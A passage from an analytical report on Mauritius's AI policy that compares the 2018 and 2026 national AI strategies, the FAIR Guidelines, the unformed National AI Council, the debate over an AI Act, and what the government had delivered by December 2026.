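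Of the two measures, the advisory rules are more likely to have come from the strategy. The working group had noticed that Mauritian companies were already offering automated investment advice, and it had complained that financial regulation was out of date. A licence for automated advisers addresses both points. But Thakoor did not mention the strategy in the remarks that Sovereign Group quotes, and a regulator that wanted to attract fund managers had enough reason to write such rules without it. The link is also uncertain for payments, another area where the working group had found the old rules a hindrance. The Bank of Mauritius issued licensing regulations for payment services on 25 May 2021, but under a 2018 Act, so that reform may have begun before the working group reported.

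Neither the sandbox nor the advisory rules can be traced to the strategy without further evidence, such as a minister's speech or a cabinet paper citing the 2018 report.

### Two official versions of the outcome

The government gave the OECD conflicting answers on whether the strategy had been evaluated. In the OECD entry that describes what became of the MAIC, the answer is "No", and the strategy is listed as inactive and complete, with 2018 as both its first and last year. In the entry that mentions the unofficial mandate, the answer is "Yes", with a note that the results are not public, and the strategy is listed as "proposed or under development".

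Mauritius's contact point added both entries on 9 July 2025. The OECD's analysts last updated the "Yes" entry in August 2025 and the "No" entry in December, so they checked the "No" more recently. The "No" also fits better with the rest of the record, since an evaluator would have had few projects to examine and no council to consult. The "Yes" could refer to an internal review that the ministry never published.

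Neither "under development" nor "complete" describes the strategy well. The report dates from November 2018, so it was no longer under development in 2025, and "complete" is accurate only if the initiative consisted of writing the report.

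## The new government's strategy and its proposed council, 2025 and 2026

Navinchandra Ramgoolam replaced Jugnauth as prime minister after the general election of November 2024. His technology minister, Avinash Ramtohul, began with a broader plan, the Digital Transformation Blueprint 2025–2029, instead of reviving the 2018 strategy. The blueprint treats AI as one part of modernising the state. *Mauritius Establishes Inter-Ministerial Committee to Drive Digital Strategy* (Quenum, 2025) reported that the government unveiled the plan in May 2025 and that a committee of ministries to coordinate it, chaired by Ramtohul's ministry, first met on 26 August.

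The 2025–26 budget provided Rs 25 million (about US$550,000) to equip ministries with AI tools under a Public Sector AI Programme, according to the Economic Development Board's *Budget 2025-2026* (2025). Split evenly among 20 ministries, that is Rs 1.25 million each, probably enough for software subscriptions and some training but not much custom-built software. Start-ups and small firms could also claim tax deductions on AI investments of up to Rs 150,000. At the standard company tax rate of 15%, this saves a firm at most Rs 22,500.

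Some of the smaller measures resemble proposals from 2018. The government promised a compulsory AI module in public higher education, where the earlier working group had wanted compulsory programming. It also promised AI subscriptions for food producers, a start-up programme and an AI Unit inside the technology ministry.

The AI Unit is the clearest institutional difference from 2018, when the working group left its plan to a council that did not yet exist. The United Nations Development Programme's report on the strategy's launch (UNDP, 2026) credits the unit with leading work on both the strategy and the FAIR Guidelines. The strategy makes the unit responsible for coordination and oversight, but does not name its head or give its budget.

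### A business leader in the chair

The ministry set up five working groups, on governance and ethics, automation in government, research and innovation, training and awareness, and flagship projects. Kevin Ramkaloan, chief executive of the business association Business Mauritius, chaired a core team above them. In his foreword to the strategy, Ramkaloan writes that government, business, universities and civil society all had representatives in the groups. This partly answers Wanjiru and Sani's objection that officials had written the 2018 strategy with little help from the companies they expected to invest.

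UNDP also ran consultations, using its AI Landscape Assessment, a method for judging how ready a country is to use AI. Participants included telecoms operators, energy companies, start-ups, the health and financial sectors, and the EDB. As UNDP (2026) described the discussions in March, participants thought Mauritius had plenty of technology graduates but needed more people with applied skills, such as machine-learning engineers. They also wanted better data sharing and enough computing capacity, which depends on the island's energy supply.

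It is hard to tell how much these consultations changed the strategy. Ramgoolam's foreword is dated 13 February 2026, but a month later UNDP still said it was helping the government formulate the strategy. UNDP also promised an implementation roadmap and an "investment map", neither of which is in the published strategy.

Ramtohul launched the strategy on 9 April 2026 in Phoenix, a town in central Mauritius. According to its text, the strategy covers 2025 to 2029 "and beyond", but the Mauritius AI Unit's *Public AI Documents* site labels it 2025–2030.

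### Six dimensions

The Government of Mauritius organises the strategy into six "dimensions":

- digital infrastructure, including shared computing power, a sovereign cloud for government and business, and an AI technology park;
- innovation, with regulatory sandboxes, an AI Innovation Fund and public workshops equipped with robotics kits and 3D printers;
- "AI for All", a programme of AI literacy and training;
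- governance;
- adoption by government and business;
- international collaboration, including a fellowship for foreign researchers and an annual African AI summit.

AI for All takes up 13 of the document's roughly 70 pages, more than any other dimension, and differs most from the 2018 strategy. It divides the population into nine groups, from pre-primary children to policymakers, and sets out what each should learn. Retirees would learn everyday AI use and online safety, and organisers would use radio, print and mobile units to reach people without a good internet connection. The programme also provides for gender equality and disability. At least on paper, this answers the main complaints that Hendawy and Ansari, and Hadebe and Chetty, made about the 2018 strategy.

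Most of the applications are familiar, such as traffic lights that adjust to congestion, precision farming, fraud detection and chatbots. An important new one is crime pattern analysis, which the strategy says must have strict human oversight. The strategy calls its use cases "indicative and exploratory" and states that they are not commitments or decisions on who would pay. It gives no costs, and no dates for the three phases of AI for All.

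The chapter on international collaboration lists "low operationalisation of MOUs" among the country's problems, meaning that Mauritius has signed memoranda of understanding and done little with them. The text gives no examples, but the EDB's 2018 memorandum with Huawei was an agreement of this kind.

### Sector regulators and the FAIR Guidelines

The strategy recommends against "immediately enacting a single, rigid AI Act". Existing regulators would instead write rules or codes of practice for their own fields: the FSC for investment firms, the Bank of Mauritius for banks, the Higher Education Commission for universities, and so on. The FSC and the Higher Education Commission had already issued guidance on AI, from which the strategy draws its nine ethical principles. A National AI Council would coordinate the regulators.

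The Ministry of Information Technology, Communication and Innovation's *FAIR Guidelines for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) are meant to provide a common starting point. They cover AI from design to decommissioning, including foreign systems used in Mauritius, and sort systems into low, medium, high and unacceptable risk. Under the guidelines, organisations should do more testing and monitoring as the possible harm rises, and someone should remain accountable for each system. People affected by a decision should have a way to challenge it.

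The Guidelines state that they are "non-binding" and create no legal obligations, though the ministry intends them to inform procurement standards, sector rules and possibly legislation. They do not apply to military, national security or counter-terrorism uses, an exclusion that may or may not cover a police camera network.

TechCabal's headline, which calls ethics "mandatory, not optional", is therefore misleading. The article later says that the Guidelines carry no penalties, but it also says that systems "must undergo" bias audits and that foreign companies have to appoint local representatives. A voluntary document cannot require either. The principles could first be enforced through government procurement, because a ministry can refuse to buy a system that does not follow them.

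### Compared with 2018

| | 2018 strategy | 2026 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The EDB, for a working group of nine | The technology ministry, with the AI Unit in the lead |
| Consultation | Seven meetings in a month, then peer review at a trade show | Five working groups, a core team under a business leader, and UNDP consultations |
| Body to carry it out | The MAIC, which the government never fully set up | The AI Unit, already at work, and a National AI Council "to be constituted" |
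| Funding | No dedicated money | No figure in the text; Rs 25 million for public-sector AI in the 2025–26 budget |
| Legal force | None | None, but the government is consulting on an AI law |

The new strategy is better than the 2018 one on consultation and much better on having an office to do the work. It is only slightly better on funding. The budget money came ten months before the launch, so it was not a response to the strategy.

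The strategy calls itself the "first fully integrated national framework" to combine governance, infrastructure, training and implementation. That is just about defensible, since the 2018 report had no implementation plan, but the new text never mentions the 2018 strategy, the MAIC or the METC. The government knew what had gone wrong. One of the entries that Mauritius gave the OECD in July 2025, under the new government, concludes that the old strategy's effect would depend on "sustained political will and follow-through". A new government may not want to share credit with its predecessor, but the omission means that the strategy proposes another AI council without explaining why this one would do better.

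### The council "to be constituted"

The National AI Council appears only twice in the strategy. One passage calls it "the central coordinating authority". The other, a table of responsibilities, lists it jointly with the technology ministry for writing procurement guidelines, piloting sandboxes, and keeping registers of AI models and datasets. The strategy gives no membership, legal basis, budget or date for the council.

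TechCabal's fuller account describes a council, supported by public and private bodies and international experts, that would oversee implementation, coordinate projects and measure their social and economic impact. None of these details are in the 2026 text. The description matches the MAIC almost item by item, and the tax credits and grants TechCabal mentions also resemble the 2018 incentives. TechCabal most likely took these details from a summary of the 2018 strategy.

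The government does not appear to have formed the council by early December 2026. When Ramtohul listed the government's AI initiatives at the launch of a business survey in July, he mentioned the AI Unit, the strategy, laboratories and training programmes, according to ITWeb Africa's *Mauritius launches AI readiness survey*. He gave a similar list in a long newspaper interview at the end of August. He would probably have included the new council if it existed. Even an announcement that it had been formed would need checking, because a page from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, quotes an earlier claim that an AI council "has been set-up", apparently about the MAIC.

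The delay does less damage than it did after 2018, because the ministry can carry out all three of the council's listed tasks by itself. Coordination is harder, because an office inside one ministry is poorly placed to settle disagreements between regulators such as the Bank of Mauritius and the Data Protection Commissioner. A strategy that relies on several regulators will produce such disagreements.

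### Whether to pass an AI Act

Kwet Ng, the AI specialist who criticised the MAIC's lack of legal powers, wants a law modelled partly on the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and sets strict requirements for high-risk ones. A new Mauritius AI Regulatory Authority (MAIRA) would enforce the Mauritian law. He argued for this to Sivaramen four days after the launch, drawing on two papers his own company published in 2025.

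Ng thinks Mauritius should write rules that are compatible with the EU's and suit its own interests, because a Mauritian firm that sells credit-scoring software in Europe has to follow EU rules whatever Mauritius does. He also expects investors to prefer a place where they know who is liable when an AI system causes harm.

The trade argument for a Mauritian Act is weaker if exporters must comply with EU law anyway, because the Act would add a second set of obligations unless European regulators accepted Mauritian checks as equivalent. Ng proposes agreements with foreign regulators, but in his main example Mauritius accepts the EU's assessments, which would help European companies more than Mauritian ones.

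He is more persuasive about protecting the people affected by AI decisions. Under his proposal, a bank or ministry would have to tell a person when AI had influenced an important decision, explain the main reasons, and offer a review by an official with the power to overturn it. If the person could show harm and the involvement of AI, the organisation would have to prove that it was not at fault. The FAIR Guidelines also call for ways to challenge decisions, but a family cannot enforce them if a ministry wrongly refuses it a benefit. The Bank of Mauritius could impose similar duties on lenders, but no sector regulator has the same role for welfare payments. Claimants would have to rely on the Data Protection Commissioner and the 2017 Act, which Ng finds too vague on explanations.

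The Ministry of Information Technology, Communication and Innovation has mostly practical reasons for going slowly. It wrote the Guidelines for "a small, open economy with limited administrative capacity" and wants to avoid rules that are premature or too rigid. Regulators can issue guidance now, learn from pilots, and leave legislation for cases where the risk justifies it.

Ng acknowledges the shortage of people. He puts the whole information technology and outsourcing workforce at about 34,500, too few to staff a credible regulator, a strong research university, start-ups and large companies' AI projects at the same time. He proposes that MAIRA start small, spending its first year on banned practices and transparency and beginning to assess high-risk systems in the second. It would pay more than the civil service, partly out of registration fees. Specialists from companies and universities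 would work there for fixed terms, and its own staff would spend a year at places such as the FSC or a foreign regulator. This is sensible, but every engineer MAIRA hired would be one fewer for the companies it regulated. Ng also has an interest in the outcome, since he runs an AI consultancy that has just opened in Mauritius and new rules tend to create work for consultants.

The two sides have since moved closer. allAfrica's *Ile Maurice* (2026), a report from the newspaper L'Express, describes Ramtohul's answers to the MP Manoj Seeburn's questions about deepfakes, disinformation and privacy. The minister said he was consulting the Attorney General, aiming to define an AI law by 2027 based on the FAIR principles. He also mentioned an agreement with India's government for expertise. His plan is consistent with the strategy, which had only advised against an immediate Act, but it came less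 than three months after the launch. The two sides still disagree about whether the law would create a regulator like MAIRA or simply give the existing ones more powers.

### What the government had delivered by December 2026

Ramtohul said in the Mauritius Times' *We cannot purchase our way into becoming an AI nation* (31 August 2026) that the government was "already moving from policy to delivery". His main example was a new AI Innovation Lab. The lab is useful but small, with a training room of 24 computers and an electronics laboratory for robotics and sensors, and is open to students, researchers and entrepreneurs.

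KOREK!, an app that brings government services together, began with drivers' penalty points. By August it also offered driving licence details, electricity information, pension estimates and water leak reporting. Ramtohul describes only the leak reporting as AI-assisted.

The strategy's "landmark innovation" is DIVA, a virtual assistant meant to become citizens' default way to use government mobile services. The AI Unit has built a prototype that answers questions about the Blueprint, the strategy and the FAIR Guidelines. According to its site, the ministry is procuring the official DIVA separately. The prototype sends users' questions to a model from the American company Anthropic. This is a cheap and reasonable way to test the idea, but it also shows how far Mauritius is from the technological independence that the strategy's sovereign cloud is meant to provide.

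The government's largest promise is training. Ramtohul said that the 2026–27 budget aims to give practical AI training to 50,000 Mauritians, about 4% of the population. In November, Mauritius Telecom and Amazon Web Services announced a plan to train the same number within a year through a free online platform, according to Le Mauricien's *Tour d’horizon IA à Maurice*. The government may intend to reach its target this way, although the course also covers general digital skills and cloud computing. The paper's editorial raised the concern that large companies would buy servers and hire specialists while small firms fell behind. Neither a short online course nor a tax saving of Rs 22,500 will close that gap.

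The business survey that the Mauritius Chamber of Commerce and Industry (MCCI) and two partner organisations launched on 27 July should at least show how wide the gap is (MCCI, *Launch of National Survey on AI Adoption, Readiness and Governance*, 2026). Wanjiru and Sani had wanted this sort of stocktaking done before the government wrote its 2018 strategy. The survey began three months after the new strategy's launch.

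Ramtohul acknowledged that ministries have different databases, procedures and laws, that data standards are poor, and that skills take time to build. Asked how he would measure success, he said the test was whether technology had made dealing with the state "demonstrably easier, faster and more transparent". That test suits a pension app, but he gave no baseline or target, and the test would not measure whether AI had become the new economic pillar that the strategy also promises. Replying in the Mauritius Times article *Mauritius Needs an Ai Decision-Rights Map Before it Scales* (2026), Gleb Tsipursky argued that training would not be enough without explicit rules on when AI can act.

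The opposition was harsher. At a workshop that the party Fron Militan Progresis held on 22 November, opposition leader Chetan Baboolall complained that Europe had an AI Act while Mauritius still had nothing, and said the strategy was mostly an "effet d'annonce", an announcement made for show. Le Mauricien's *L'intelligence Artificielle* reports that the party also questioned the government's plan for an "AI City" at Côte-d'Or, because data centres need power and the island was already short of water. Avinash Meetoo, who advised the technology ministry in 2018 and is now a party member, also spoke. He expected the party to finish its own AI report within two months.
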